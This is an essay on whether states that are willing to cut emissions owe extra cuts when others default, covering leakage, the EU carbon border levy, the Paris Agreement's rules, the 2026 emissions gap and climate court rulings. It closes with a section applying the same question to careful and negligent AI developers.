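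Brandt (2003) reports in *Unilateral actions* that Hoel thought it "might not be particularly sensible" for campaigners to push their own government into cutting alone. Hoel showed that a lone cut could raise total emissions if the states negotiate a treaty afterwards, because a state that has already shown it will cut anyway may get less in return.

Schmidt and colleagues tested whether free-riding explains weak climate policy by comparing countries' average carbon prices in 2020. A free-riding government counts only the damage within its own borders, so one with ten times as many citizens should, other things being equal, set a carbon price ten times as high. After accounting for income, expected climate damage and other differences, they found no such pattern. Sweden has a high carbon tax and the more populous United States has no national one, which is the reverse of what the theory predicts.

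This is good evidence that governments don't set carbon prices by working out their own share of the damage. It doesn't show that they would keep their policies unchanged if a neighbour did more. Showing that would require testing how they react. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that lobbying, fear of foreign competition and lack of public support may matter more. If so, France should worry more about objections from steel companies than about other governments' calculations.

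### When others follow

In Hoel's model, the first state's efforts don't affect the second state's costs, but in reality they can. If the first state still cuts 10 units but also pays for research that lowers *c* from 4 to 3, the second state will cut 10 units instead of 8, purely out of self-interest. Cheaper technology gives a selfish state a reason to cut more, whereas extra cuts by other states have the opposite effect.

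Solar power is the best-known example. In 2000, when panels were still very expensive, Germany began to guarantee high payments for solar electricity. Manufacturers, increasingly in China, expanded to meet the demand, and the price of panels fell by about 90% in the 2010s. German households paid a lot for a small amount of power, so the policy was an expensive way to cut German emissions. But buyers in India and Texas now get cheap panels partly because of it. The size of Germany's contribution is hard to determine, since other countries also subsidised solar power and China invested heavily in its factories.

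A state's purchases usually lower the cost of a technology more when little of it has been made. For many technologies, the cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles. Suppose the figure is 20%. A state that buys 100 units when the world has made only 100 doubles the total and lowers the cost by 20%. If it buys the same 100 units when the world has made 1,000, the cost falls by about 3%. A willing state that wants to help other states cut emissions should therefore spend on products that are still rare and expensive, such as steel made with hydrogen, rather than on more solar panels.

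Early cuts can also give other states information. In Brandt's model, no state knows at first what cuts will cost, but costs are similar everywhere. If one state learns that they are low and says so, the others have no reason to believe it, because it would want them to cut more whatever the cost. Large cuts are better evidence, because making them would be foolish if costs were high. Brandt also warns that the state that goes first tends to be the one that expects the strongest response from others, so it has probably overestimated that response.

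A state that cuts emissions first also takes away other states' excuses for not cutting. A government can't easily tell its voters that a modern economy needs coal when the country next door has stopped using it. But it might instead argue that its neighbour is already dealing with the problem, so we need to check what governments have done.

Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff found in *Global benefits of the international diffusion of carbon pricing policies* that when one country adopts a carbon price, others become more likely to do so. For a neighbouring country, the probability rises by several percentage points on average. In their simulations, the resulting cuts by imitators could be larger than the country's own cuts for many countries. A summary of their work on climatechange.ie, *Leadership in carbon pricing encourages other countries to follow*, concludes that free-riding does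 not seem to be the main response to leadership, and that imitation matters most for countries with low emissions, which have little to cut at home.

Neighbours often adopt similar policies for shared reasons, such as a common trade partner or a change in public opinion, which are hard to distinguish from imitation. The simulated cuts also depend on how strict the copied policies are. The research is about whether countries adopt a carbon price at all. It therefore supports the view that France's first 10 units encourage others to start, but it gives much less reason to think that going from 10 to 16.7 to take up the slack encourages them further.

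### Maltais on going first

Aaron Maltais's proposal that powerful states take costly first steps builds on Shue's call for leadership. In *Failing international climate politics and the fairness of going first*, Maltais compares climate change with the hole in the ozone layer, which states dealt with much more successfully. A few rich countries made most of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer and were also among the worst affected. The United States stood to gain so much from a ban that it was worth acting alone, and cheap substitutes soon appeared.

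None of this was true of climate change when Maltais was writing. Emissions came from nearly every industry and region, the worst harm would fall on poor countries and later generations, and nobody was sure that clean energy could run a large economy. He thinks powerful states can do more about this last obstacle in the near term than about the others. If they show that their people can live well while emissions fall fast, other governments will have less to fear from a strict treaty.

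Cutting emissions before other states do is expensive. Maltais cites a 2009 modelling study in which the mostly rich members of the OECD start cutting in 2012, Brazil, Russia, India and China join in 2031, and the rest of the world follows in 2051. The OECD countries' costs in 2016 are about $200 billion, twice what they would be if everyone had started together. The states that go first also can't be sure that anyone will follow, or that later negotiators will give them credit for what they have spent.

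Maltais nevertheless denies that this requires leaders to do more than their fair share. He separates the burden of running a fair scheme from the burden of starting one. Who should set up a country's tax system is a different question from how much more honest taxpayers should pay when others cheat. The start-up burden can also be divided fairly, and he would give the largest share to the highly developed members of the G20, a group of major economies, because they have emitted and gained the most and are the most able to act.

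One could object that there would be no start-up cost if every state did its part, so the leaders are still paying for other states' failures. Maltais answers that people accept such costs within their own countries. Courts and tax inspectors would be unnecessary if everyone behaved well voluntarily, yet most of us think that even well-behaved people should help pay for them. Someone who rejects this reasoning for climate change would have to reject many ordinary political duties too.

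Maltais's answer is good, but it doesn't establish a duty to take up the slack. Suppose that starting the scheme costs 20 units, which five leading states should share at 4 each. If the United States and Japan refuse, the other three can pay 4 each and leave 8 units missing, or pay about 6.7 each to cover the whole cost. Maltais says explicitly that he isn't addressing which of these they must do. He also doesn't ask leaders to carry on alone until the whole world has changed over.

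His argument depends on the chance that other states will follow. In *A Climate of Disorder* (2016), Maltais lists further obstacles to cooperation, including the influence of fossil fuel companies, which a successful demonstration in Europe won't remove. The United States has left the Paris Agreement even though solar power is now cheap, which shows that cheap technology isn't enough to bring about a treaty. But a Texas power company that builds a solar farm to save money cuts emissions whether or not the United States has joined a treaty.

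### A levy at the border

The EU tries to limit leakage through trade by charging importers for the carbon dioxide released in producing iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. This charge is called the carbon border adjustment mechanism. Suppose an Indian mill releases 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel and the EU's carbon price is €80. At the full rate, the European importer owes €160 per tonne of steel. If the mill has paid €20 per tonne of carbon dioxide in India, the importer owes €120. An importer therefore has no reason to prefer Indian steel just because its maker pays less for carbon. The Indian government also has a reason to introduce its own carbon price, since it would then collect some of the money that would otherwise go to the EU.

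The levy has been fully in force since January 2026 and is meant to replace the free permits (Neder 2026, *A guide to the EU CBAM*). Nobody has paid it yet, because importers can't buy certificates for their 2026 imports until 1 February 2027 (Silva 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). In November 2026 the European Commission set the rules for deducting carbon prices paid abroad and recognised Turkey's trading system (Haas 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). On 1 December EU governments and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal to strengthen the levy (Council of the EU 2026, *Carbon border adjustment mechanism*).

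In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, border charges lowered the leakage rate by about 8 percentage points. At a rate of 27%, that would raise the net effect of 10 extra units from 7.3 to 8.1. The charge doesn't prevent leakage through fuel prices, because coal that Europe doesn't burn is still cheaper for everyone else. It also doesn't fully prevent leakage through trade. In *A Reciprocal Update for the EU-ETS I*, Hesse (2026) judged in March that the charge did not yet do enough to protect European exporters, who compete abroad with companies that pay no carbon price, or manufacturers further down the supply chain. For example, a French carmaker pays more for steel, while a foreign rival can make a car from cheap steel and ship it to France.

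The levy may reduce emissions more by influencing other governments. *Carbon pricing beyond borders* (2026), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, covers 163 countries from 2014 to 2025. Countries that sold more of the affected goods to the EU became more likely to announce a carbon price after the Commission previewed the levy in 2019. Each additional percentage point of exposure raised the probability of adopting one by about 2%. The effect was mostly in high-income and upper-middle-income countries, probably because poorer ones lack the institutions to run such a system. Exporters in those poorer countries will pay the EU instead of their own governments.

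This is part of why many poorer countries object. India and South Africa have repeatedly complained that the EU is imposing its own carbon price on them, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026), and the dispute resurfaced at the 2025 UN climate conference in Brazil. Small Indian companies face extra costs and must report their emissions in detail, as Das (2026) describes in *EU's carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure*.

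European leaders say the levy makes competition fair. Andre and Pirlot reject this defence because they find it strange to even out only the carbon price when steelmakers also differ in their taxes, labour laws, natural resources and colonial history. They also see no good reason to apply equality of opportunity, an ideal for people, to companies.

They take the argument from preventing climate harm more seriously, and agree that avoiding harm should come before sharing burdens fairly. But lost export income can also damage people's health and livelihoods, which climate policy is supposed to protect. They conclude that a just levy would charge poorer countries less or exempt some for a time, even though some emissions would then leak.

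The extra leakage might be small enough to accept. If exemptions raised the leakage rate from 20% to 22%, France's 10 extra units of cuts would lower the world total by 7.8 units instead of 8, and France could make up the difference by cutting about another quarter of a unit. This seems better than making Indian steelworkers bear the cost. The main risk is that companies would build dirty plants in exempt countries, which would increase leakage. Bruckner and colleagues also mention charging everyone and sending the revenue to developing countries. That would keep the incentive to produce cleanly, though the money might never reach the small exporters who lost orders.

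### Which kind of extra effort holds up best

In 2011, Hohl and Roser responded to the objection that extra cuts are ineffective by arguing that nobody had made the empirical case for it, and that even if somebody did, willing states could still take up the slack in other forms. The first claim has held up fairly well. Later research has found some leakage and good reasons to expect more, but little evidence that other states undo most of a willing group's cuts. The second claim is also true, though each form of extra effort has its own weaknesses.

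Paying for cuts abroad looks like the cheapest option. The Tony Blair Institute's *International carbon markets* cites estimates that closing coal plants early in Indonesia could cost as little as $12 to $13 per tonne of carbon dioxide. If a tonne costs France $120 at home, the same money buys about ten tonnes there. But an interview published by the Max Planck Society, *Carbon credits have hardly led to any additional climate protection*, sums up 20 years of evidence that carbon credit schemes have generally not delivered the cuts they promised. If only one in five of those tonnes were real, France would still get two tonnes for the price of one at home, but if the coal plant was going to close anyway, the money would not reduce emissions at all.

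The seller may also count the cut towards its own pledge, so that France pays for something the seller already owed. Fabre proposes that countries not buy cuts from a state that is failing to meet its target. This would prevent some of the waste but also rule out many of the places where coal plants most need to close. Paying to close a plant abroad is worth the money when someone can check that the plant would otherwise have kept running. Leakage can occur there too, since another Indonesian plant may burn the coal.

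Extra cuts at home are easier to verify. On the present evidence, higher emissions elsewhere probably don't offset most of each cut, especially when several large economies act together and cancel the permits they no longer need. This supports a weaker form of Schwenkenbecher's second premise, in which an extra unit cut at home prevents somewhat less than a unit's worth of harm. On her view, a state that can bear the cost of cutting 6.7 extra units still owes the victims those cuts, but the victims get perhaps 5 units of benefit.

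The objection is weakest against developing technology, because other states will adopt cleaner methods out of self-interest if those methods lower their costs. But the results are harder to predict, and a failed research programme cuts nothing. Technology also works slowly, and little of the carbon budget for 1.5°C is left. A willing state therefore has reason to look for extra cuts that also lower costs for others. For example, if France closed its steelworks, American plants might get the orders, but if it paid to convert them to hydrogen and the method became cheap, the American plants might eventually convert too.

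## What the Paris Agreement does when pledges fall short

If France decided to cut 16.7 units instead of 10, it would do so as a party to the Paris Agreement, which nearly every state has joined. The governments that adopted the treaty in 2015 knew their first pledges were too weak to meet its temperature goal, and they set up regular reviews to raise them. They wrote no rule about who should make cuts that another state fails to make.

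### The rules, article by article

Article 4.2 requires each party to submit a nationally determined contribution (NDC), a climate pledge it sets for itself. The party must also take measures at home aimed at meeting the pledge, but the treaty doesn't oblige it to succeed. A state that pledges to cut 10 units of emissions, makes a real effort and cuts only 7 has kept to the rules. A state that owes 10, pledges 4 and cuts 4 may have kept to them too, unless somebody can show that it should have pledged more.

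Under Article 4.3, each new pledge is to go beyond the last one and reflect the state's "highest possible ambition". A critic could argue that, read literally, this requires more than a fair share, because it concerns what a state can do. If France can cut 16.7 units, it should have pledged 16.7 from the start, even if every other state was cutting its fair share of 10. The article softens this standard by referring to states' different responsibilities and capabilities. The standard also doesn't change when another state defaults. If the United States leaves, a state that already pledges the most it can has nothing to add, and a state that pledges less should have pledged more anyway.

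Under Article 4.9, parties submit new pledges every five years. Article 14 adds a global stocktake to review progress, also every five years. The first ended in Dubai in 2023 and the next is due in 2028. The stocktake covers only "collective progress". In the example of ten states, it would show that 60 units of cuts had been made and 40 were missing, but it wouldn't identify the four defaulters or require the other six to cut another 6.7 units each. Governments must use the findings when they prepare their next pledges, but in a "nationally determined manner", so each of the six decides for itself whether to make up any of the missing 40 units.

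Article 15 sets up a compliance committee that has to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". The committee can open a case when a state has submitted no pledge, but its rules forbid it to judge what a pledge contains. Changemakr Asia's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026) reports that when the committee met in July 2026, forty-five states had not submitted the pledge due in February 2025, and twelve of them had ignored the committee's repeated attempts to find out why. The committee decided to invite those twelve to its next meeting.

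The Kyoto Protocol was much stricter. If a rich state missed its target, it had to make up the missing cuts in the next period, with 30% added as a penalty. A state that fell 6 units short would have owed an extra 7.8. This rule assigned the missing cuts to the state that had failed to make them, as Miller would recommend. But Canada, which was heading for a large shortfall, announced in December 2011 that it was leaving the protocol, and it left before anyone could apply the penalty. The Paris Agreement has no penalties, which gives states less reason to leave, although the United States has now left it twice.

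Article 6 lets states trade cuts. In one of the first deals, Switzerland paid for electric buses in Bangkok. Switzerland can count the avoided emissions towards its own pledge, and Thailand must add them back to its own total so that the two countries don't both count them. Trading changes where a cut happens and who pays for it. It helps a state that wants to meet its pledge cheaply, but a state that doesn't care about its pledge has no reason to buy anything.

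### Pledges with conditions

A conditional commitment is a promise to act that takes effect, or lapses, depending on what others do. Around the 2009 Copenhagen summit, Australia, the European Union and others made their larger offers conditional on other states' cuts. Suppose six states each offer to cut 12 units if everyone takes part, and 10 otherwise. If four other states default, the world loses the cuts those four would have made, plus 2 units from each of the six, or 12 more in total.

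Most conditional NDCs under the Paris Agreement come from developing countries, and the conditions are about money, technology and training. In 2022 Indonesia pledged to keep its 2030 emissions about 32% below the level it would otherwise expect, or 43% below with international support. Indonesia's pledge is unaffected if the United States keeps its coal plants open, but Indonesia may not get the support it needs for the higher figure if the United States stops paying for climate projects abroad.

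In 2025 the United States cancelled $4 billion it had promised to the Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in poorer countries. If Germany supplied the money instead, it would be taking up the slack, and some of the resulting emission cuts might be in Indonesia. But carrying out the conditional pledges as well as the unconditional ones would lower expected warming by only about 0.1°C, according to 2025 projections by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which Gardiner discusses.

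Rich states now mostly make their pledges without conditions, so when the United States left the Paris Agreement, no clause raised or lowered the European pledge. A conditional offer like those made at Copenhagen might have been lowered.

### The gap in 2026

UNEP measures the emissions gap every year. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints the summary of UNEP's latest report, which compares the pledges with two paths. The first gives a two-in-three chance of keeping peak warming to 1.9°C. The second limits the overshoot of 1.5°C to the smallest still possible, with warming probably peaking at 1.7–1.8°C and about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100.

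| Cut in global emissions from 2025 levels | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges, if states fully carry them out | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Path that stays below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Path with the lowest overshoot of 1.5°C | 18% | 45% |

The world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. Even if states carried out all their pledges, including the conditional ones, emissions in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes above the lowest-overshoot path and 6 billion above the path that stays below 2°C.

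The figure of 16 billion is low only because UNEP changed the benchmark. The gap would be 25 billion tonnes if measured against the path in UNEP's 2025 report, which assumed that deep cuts had begun in 2020. The new benchmark leaves out the other 9 billion because it is too late to make those cuts. Caney lists accepting a weaker target as one response to non-compliance, and here the target has weakened without any government deciding to weaken it.

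States have left some of the missing work to later generations. On the lowest-overshoot path, people will have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, which is more than seven years of emissions at the 2026 rate. UNEP is uncertain whether they can. The treaty doesn't assign this removal to any state either.

The UN climate secretariat, which adds up the pledges separately, found in October 2026 that they would cut emissions to 6% below their 2019 level by 2035, while limiting warming to 1.5°C requires a cut of about 60%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*. A year earlier, before the American withdrawal took effect, the secretariat had forecast a 10% drop by 2035, according to IntelliNews' *UN forecasts 10% drop in emissions by 2035*. The secretariat's 6% is lower than UNEP's 11–15%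 at least partly because it is measured from 2019, when the world emitted less than in 2025.

According to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026), UNEP expects warming of 2.6°C by 2100 if states meet their pledges and 2.8°C if they continue their current policies. Meeting every pledge would therefore avoid only 0.2°C of warming. Most of the shortfall is cuts that states never pledged to make, which the compliance committee is not allowed to examine.

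### The American withdrawal

The United States gave notice on 27 January 2025 that it was leaving the Paris Agreement, and the withdrawal took effect a year later under Article 28. It had also left in November 2020 and rejoined within four months. Returning may be harder this time because only parties to the 1992 UN climate convention can join the Agreement, and on 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the government to leave the convention too. That withdrawal also takes a year from formal notice, so the United States will remain a party to the convention until at least January 2027. American lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin the convention without a new Senate vote.

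The abandoned American pledge was to cut emissions by 61–66% from their 2005 level by 2035. After subtracting what forests absorb, American emissions were about 6.6 billion tonnes in 2005 and 5.5 billion in 2022, so the pledge would have lowered them to 2.2–2.6 billion. If emissions stay at their 2022 level, they will be about 3 billion tonnes above the pledged level in 2035. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) estimates that dropping the American targets adds 0.06–0.07°C to warming by the end of the century.

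The American shortfall of three billion tonnes is roughly what the whole European Union emits in a year. Even eliminating all the EU's emissions would only just cover it, and the EU has already promised most of those cuts as its own contribution. All states except the United States could together cover the shortfall by cutting a further 6% or so of their 2025 emissions. That is bearable if nearly all of them contribute, but far more than a few willing states could cut at home.

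No state appears to have raised its pledge in response. Climate Action Tracker, a research group that rates governments' climate policies, finds that the round of pledges for 2035 did not meaningfully improve the outlook. It projects 2.6°C of warming if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, the same as it projected a year earlier. Beyond Coal's *UN "Emissions Gap Report 2025"* notes that no G20 member had strengthened its 2030 target.

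The European pledge shows how little the American decision mattered. The EU, whose members pledge jointly, promised to cut emissions by between 66.25% and 72.5% from 1990 levels by 2035. The lower figure lies on a straight line from the EU's existing target of a 55% cut by 2030 to net zero in 2050. The upper figure lies on a straight line from the same 2030 target to the 90% cut that the European Commission had recommended for 2040 before Trump returned to office. Neither figure includes extra cuts to make up for those the US will not make.

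In January 2025 Michael Bloomberg's foundation said that it and other American donors would cover a small part of the shortfall by paying the United States' share of the climate secretariat's budget. This money was fairly easy to replace because everyone knew how much was missing and a few rich donors could afford it.

States that exceed their pledges are not necessarily making up for other states' shortfalls, because a pledge can be lower than a state's fair share. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) points out that states on course to meet their pledges have typically set targets much weaker than their current trends. For example, a state that owes 10 units of cuts, pledges 4 and makes 6 has beaten its pledge by half but is still 4 units short of its fair share.

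The annual UN climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026 could have produced a joint response, but it ended without agreement on its main political text, the Antalya Pact, as Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reported. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU, which threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. They write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that often sides with developing countries, and the EU would no doubt give a different account. On either account, a group of fairly willing states tried to get others to promise more and failed. Governments also couldn't agree on their joint work programme for cutting emissions or on guidance about what an NDC should contain, so both subjects move automatically to the next session's agenda.

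### What courts have required

Campaigners have had more success in national and international courts. In the *Urgenda* case of December 2019, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the Netherlands cut its emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The government had argued that Dutch emissions are a tiny part of the world's. The court replied that the European Convention on Human Rights requires each state to do its part, and that neither a small share of emissions nor other states' failure to act excuses a state from this duty.

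The 25% figure was the bottom of the 25–40% range that the UN's climate science body had reported in 2007 for rich countries as a group. The judges ordered only that much because they regarded it as the least the Netherlands had to do, and they left any further cut to politicians. Under many theories of fair shares, such a rich country would have to cut more, so the order may have fallen short of even the minimum duty.

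In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, decided in April 2024, an association of older Swiss women argued that Switzerland was failing to protect them from heatwaves. The European Court of Human Rights agreed that Switzerland had violated their right to respect for private and family life. Switzerland had missed its earlier emissions target and had never worked out how much it could still emit, through a carbon budget or in some other way. The Court rejected the argument that one country's cuts are too small to matter. It set no figure for Switzerland and left the choice of measures to the government.

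In an advisory opinion in July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, held that a state's pledge must reflect its highest possible ambition and be capable of making an adequate contribution to the temperature goal. Each state must also exercise due diligence, which means doing what can reasonably be expected of a state with its means. Advisory opinions aren't binding, but other courts take them seriously.

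The judges found a similar duty in customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Leaving the Paris Agreement therefore did not end the United States' obligations. According to the opinion, a state that stays outside the climate treaties and doesn't cooperate with their members in an equivalent way has the full burden of showing that its policies satisfy customary law.

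None of the three decisions requires a state to do more than its fair share. The governments in the Dutch and Swiss cases wanted to do less than the claimants thought they owed, and neither court had to decide who must cover the cuts that other states fail to make. But a lawyer arguing for a duty to cover those cuts could find some support in the reasoning.

The European Court asked whether reasonable measures by Switzerland would have had a real prospect of reducing the harm to the women, not whether they would have prevented it. An eleventh unit of cuts can pass this test as well as a tenth, since each prevents some warming. But the Court also spoke of each state's own share of responsibility, and a government could answer that the eleventh unit lies outside its share.

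The International Court of Justice said that pledges, taken together, should be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. One could argue that if four states pledge nothing, the other six must pledge enough to make up the difference. The Court didn't draw this conclusion, and due diligence seems to count against it, because it judges each state by its own conduct. If the six have done everything one could reasonably expect of them and the total is still 60 units, the legal fault can lie with the other four. But due diligence also becomes stricter as the threat becomes more serious. The threat grows when some states default, so a court might then expect more of every state. No international court has yet decided a case on that basis.

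### Whether an over-performing state can reclaim anything

The moral claim to repayment has almost no counterpart in the Paris Agreement. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a state that beat its target could carry the surplus forward, and Australia planned for years to count its surplus towards its Paris pledge before dropping the idea in 2020. The Paris Agreement has no general rule of this kind, so if France pledges to cut 10 units and cuts 16.7, it gets no credit for the extra 6.7 in the next round.

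France could sell the extra units to another state under Article 6. Suppose Germany buys all 6.7 and counts them towards its own pledge of 10. Germany then needs to cut only 3.3 at home, and the two states together cut 20 units, just as they would have if each had cut 10. France gets its money back, but the units it sold no longer make up for any of the American shortfall. If a buyer paid for the units and cancelled them instead, they would still help make up for the shortfall, but the buyer would be the one covering it.

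Schwenkenbecher suggests that states making extra cuts now wait to be compensated with slower cuts later, which is also risky under these rules. Under Article 4.3, each new pledge is supposed to go beyond the last one. If France formally raises its pledge to 16.7 units, a later pledge of 3.3 would break this rule. If it pledges 10 but cuts 16.7, its next pledge only has to exceed 10. The rule thus gives a willing state a reason to leave its extra cuts out of its pledge, which would make other governments less likely to notice them and follow.

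France could try to recover its costs through the general law on state responsibility. A state that breaks its obligations must repair the injury it causes, which can include repaying what the injured state spent to prevent further damage. In 2018 the International Court of Justice ordered Nicaragua to pay Costa Rica about $379,000 after Nicaraguan workers dug channels on Costa Rican territory. Part of the sum was for a dyke that Costa Rica had built across one of the channels.

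France's extra cuts resemble the dyke in that they limit damage another state is causing. But Costa Rica built on its own land to protect its own river, whereas France would be spending mostly to protect people elsewhere, and a court might regard this as generosity. France would also need a court that can hear the case. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, so the court probably could not judge a climate claim against it without US consent.

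### Whether the treaty has failed

Since the treaty doesn't assign the missing cuts, somebody has to persuade governments to make them. Caney proposed in 2016 that civil society use the regular reviews to do this. Because the reviews follow a five-year cycle, campaigners know when their government will next have to defend its pledge, and they can compare the pledge with what scientists say is needed. The stocktake is of limited help because it doesn't single out any state, so campaigners rely on outside groups such as Climate Action Tracker to rate individual states.

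In *Climate Policy after Paris*, Bourban (2026) says he once put his hopes in the five-year cycle but gave them up after the first round of new pledges, when progress had stalled. Hourdequin (2026), in *Comments on Stephen Gardiner's "We Never Had Paris"*, also sees little promise in naming and shaming, because the pledges follow no common standard. Caney's proposal has worked better in court, through Urgenda, an environmental group, and the Swiss women, who had organised themselves to sue. But lawsuits work only where judges are independent and governments obey them, and many of the worst defaulters may not meet those conditions. Pressure from civil society could therefore increase the burden on states that are already fairly willing.

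Stephen Gardiner's *We Never Had Paris* (2026) is harsher on the agreement. According to Hourdequin's summary, Gardiner finds serious failings in the agreement's ambition, universality, compliance and fairness. He argues that governments are celebrating a "shadow solution", a measure that looks like an answer but leaves the problem to the next generation. He wants a global constitutional convention to represent future people.

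UNEP defended the treaty in its 2025 report, and one of its main arguments was that projected warming has fallen since 2015. In his reply to commentators, Gardiner compares this to a sports coach who promises a winning season, loses most of the games, and asks for credit because the team beat a few weak opponents. He argues that a treaty that aims to prevent dangerous warming should be judged by whether it does so, and that any improvement at all is too low a standard. He also doubts that the treaty caused the improvement, since states often pledge what they were going to do anyway. The European pledge fits this suspicion well, because both ends of its range fall on lines the EU had already drawn.

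Gardiner is right that the fall in projected warming doesn't by itself show that the treaty works. But his criticism needs the same caution, because the fact that emissions are too high doesn't show that the treaty raised them or that a stricter one would have lowered them. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol, which had penalties, and the American Senate never approved it. Gardiner also argues that the Paris process has taken a great deal of time and energy. That is a real drawback, but it is hard to know whether governments would have used the time for something better.

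Schmidtz and Shahar (2026), in *We never had Paris*, agree with Gardiner that the treaty has broken down, but object to his description of climate change as a "perfect moral storm". A perfect storm is a freak event, so the phrase implies that states would cooperate in normal conditions. Schmidtz and Shahar think that diplomacy normally fails at problems this hard, which makes failure predictable but not inevitable.

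This disagreement affects how much a willing state should take on. If the failure were rare, France could cut 16.7 units for a few years and expect the others to resume their cuts. If it is normal, France is more like the lifeguard who has to cover for her colleague all summer, and its complaint of unfairness grows stronger each year. It would then make sense for France to choose a level of extra effort it can keep up for decades.

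Hourdequin accepts most of Gardiner's diagnosis but worries about its effect on readers. Some of her students conclude from it that ethics is useless in climate policy and that poor countries will have to pay rich ones to cut emissions, as Posner and Weisbach's approach might require. If enough people reason like this, their pessimism will be partly self-fulfilling. She also describes a habit among people who do care about the climate, the "handoff approach", as when a lecturer explains how bad things are and then tells students that their generation can fix it. Relying on later generations to remove 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide looks like the same habit on a much larger scale.

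Bourban considers three options. Governments could reform the Paris system, for example by adding a calculator that compares how fair the pledges are. They could replace it with something like Gardiner's convention. Or they could supplement it with national and city policies. He prefers this last option because a new global institution would take too long. At the national level, he proposes ending fossil fuel subsidies, putting a price on emissions, spending the proceeds on renewable energy, and compensating poor households. Cities can use their powers over transport, buildings and waste even when their national government refuses to act.

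Bourban's proposal would place the burden of some of the missing American cuts on Americans, where it belongs. If Chicago and California cut emissions faster because the federal government has stopped, France will have less to make up for. Californians could still complain that Texans aren't doing their share.

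## Whether a careful AI developer can make up for a negligent rival

A few companies build the most capable AI models, and some take less care than others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the best safety methods and what developers do in practice, and concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Suppose one developer tests its models thoroughly and repairs the faults it finds, while a rival skimps on both. People then face more danger than they should, much as they do when four states out of ten cut no emissions. Does the careful developer owe more as a result?

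The danger may be large. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI, and the experts put competition between developers among the most severe. On average, they gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, by late 2030 if companies and governments add no new precautions. This estimate could be far off, but even a much lower chance would make a rival's negligence a serious matter.

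In *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem* (2023), the philosopher Tim Juvshik describes AI as a close parallel to climate change because both dangers spread beyond the country that creates them, and because others can benefit from a company's restraint without contributing. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws on climate law to argue that states have an international obligation to regulate AI. Both works are mainly about governments. Shue, Miller and the other philosophers who debate taking up the slack were writing about emissions, so applying their premises to a careful AI developer goes beyond what they claimed.

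Juvshik is right about how the harm spreads. But France can make up for emission cuts that the United States fails to make only because a tonne cut in either country has the same effect, and it is not obvious that one developer's safety work can replace another's in this way.

### Totals, lowest points and highest points

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes three ways that individual contributions can determine the amount of a common good. The amount of a summation good depends on the total of all contributions, which economists used to assume was true of every common good. The amount of a weakest-link good depends on the lowest contribution, and that of a best-shot good depends on the highest.

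Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three with a city under attack. The city's wall is a summation good if its strength depends on the builders' total work. It is a weakest-link good if the attackers will climb over its lowest stretch. Defence is a best-shot good if the city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

In *Why cooperate?*, Barrett applies the same types to goods that states supply. One country with a good enough rocket could deflect an asteroid for everyone, while a disease that survives in one country can spread again to all the others. Emission cuts add up, so they are a summation good. If protection from warming were a weakest-link good, the four states that cut nothing would hold it at zero, and France cutting 16.7 units instead of 10 would help no one in Bangladesh.

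Hirshleifer found that people undersupply weakest-link goods less than summation goods, and undersupply best-shot goods more. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) confirmed the pattern. Someone who shirks on a weakest-link good lowers the level of the good for everyone, including himself, and can't hope that others will make up the shortfall.

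That helps little if the shirker doesn't much want the good. Varian shows that the level of a weakest-link good depends on whoever has the least to gain from it relative to the cost. If one builder raises his stretch of a city wall to 10 metres and another stops at 3, attackers will come over the lower stretch, and the first builder's extra stone is wasted. Adding builders can make the city less safe, because any newcomer may be the one who cares least. An AI developer that thinks the danger is exaggerated is like the builder who stops at 3 metres.

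### Which safety goods one developer can supply

A safety good is something a developer produces that also lowers AI risk for others. Many safety goods have to pass through two stages before they protect anyone, and the stages can be of different types.

| Safety good | Who can make it | What it takes to protect people from a rival's model |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on one's own model | Each developer, for its own model | The rival has to build safeguards too |
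| Published research | One capable developer, for everyone | The rival has to apply the results |
| Shared testing tool | One capable developer, for everyone | Outsiders can run the tests, but the rival has to fix the model |
| Warning about a flaw | Whoever finds the flaw first | Whoever maintains the flawed model or program has to repair it |

A developer's safeguards on its own model are close to a weakest-link good. If Anthropic stops its model from helping with a cyberattack, the attacker can try another company's model, and extra safeguards at Anthropic won't stop him there.

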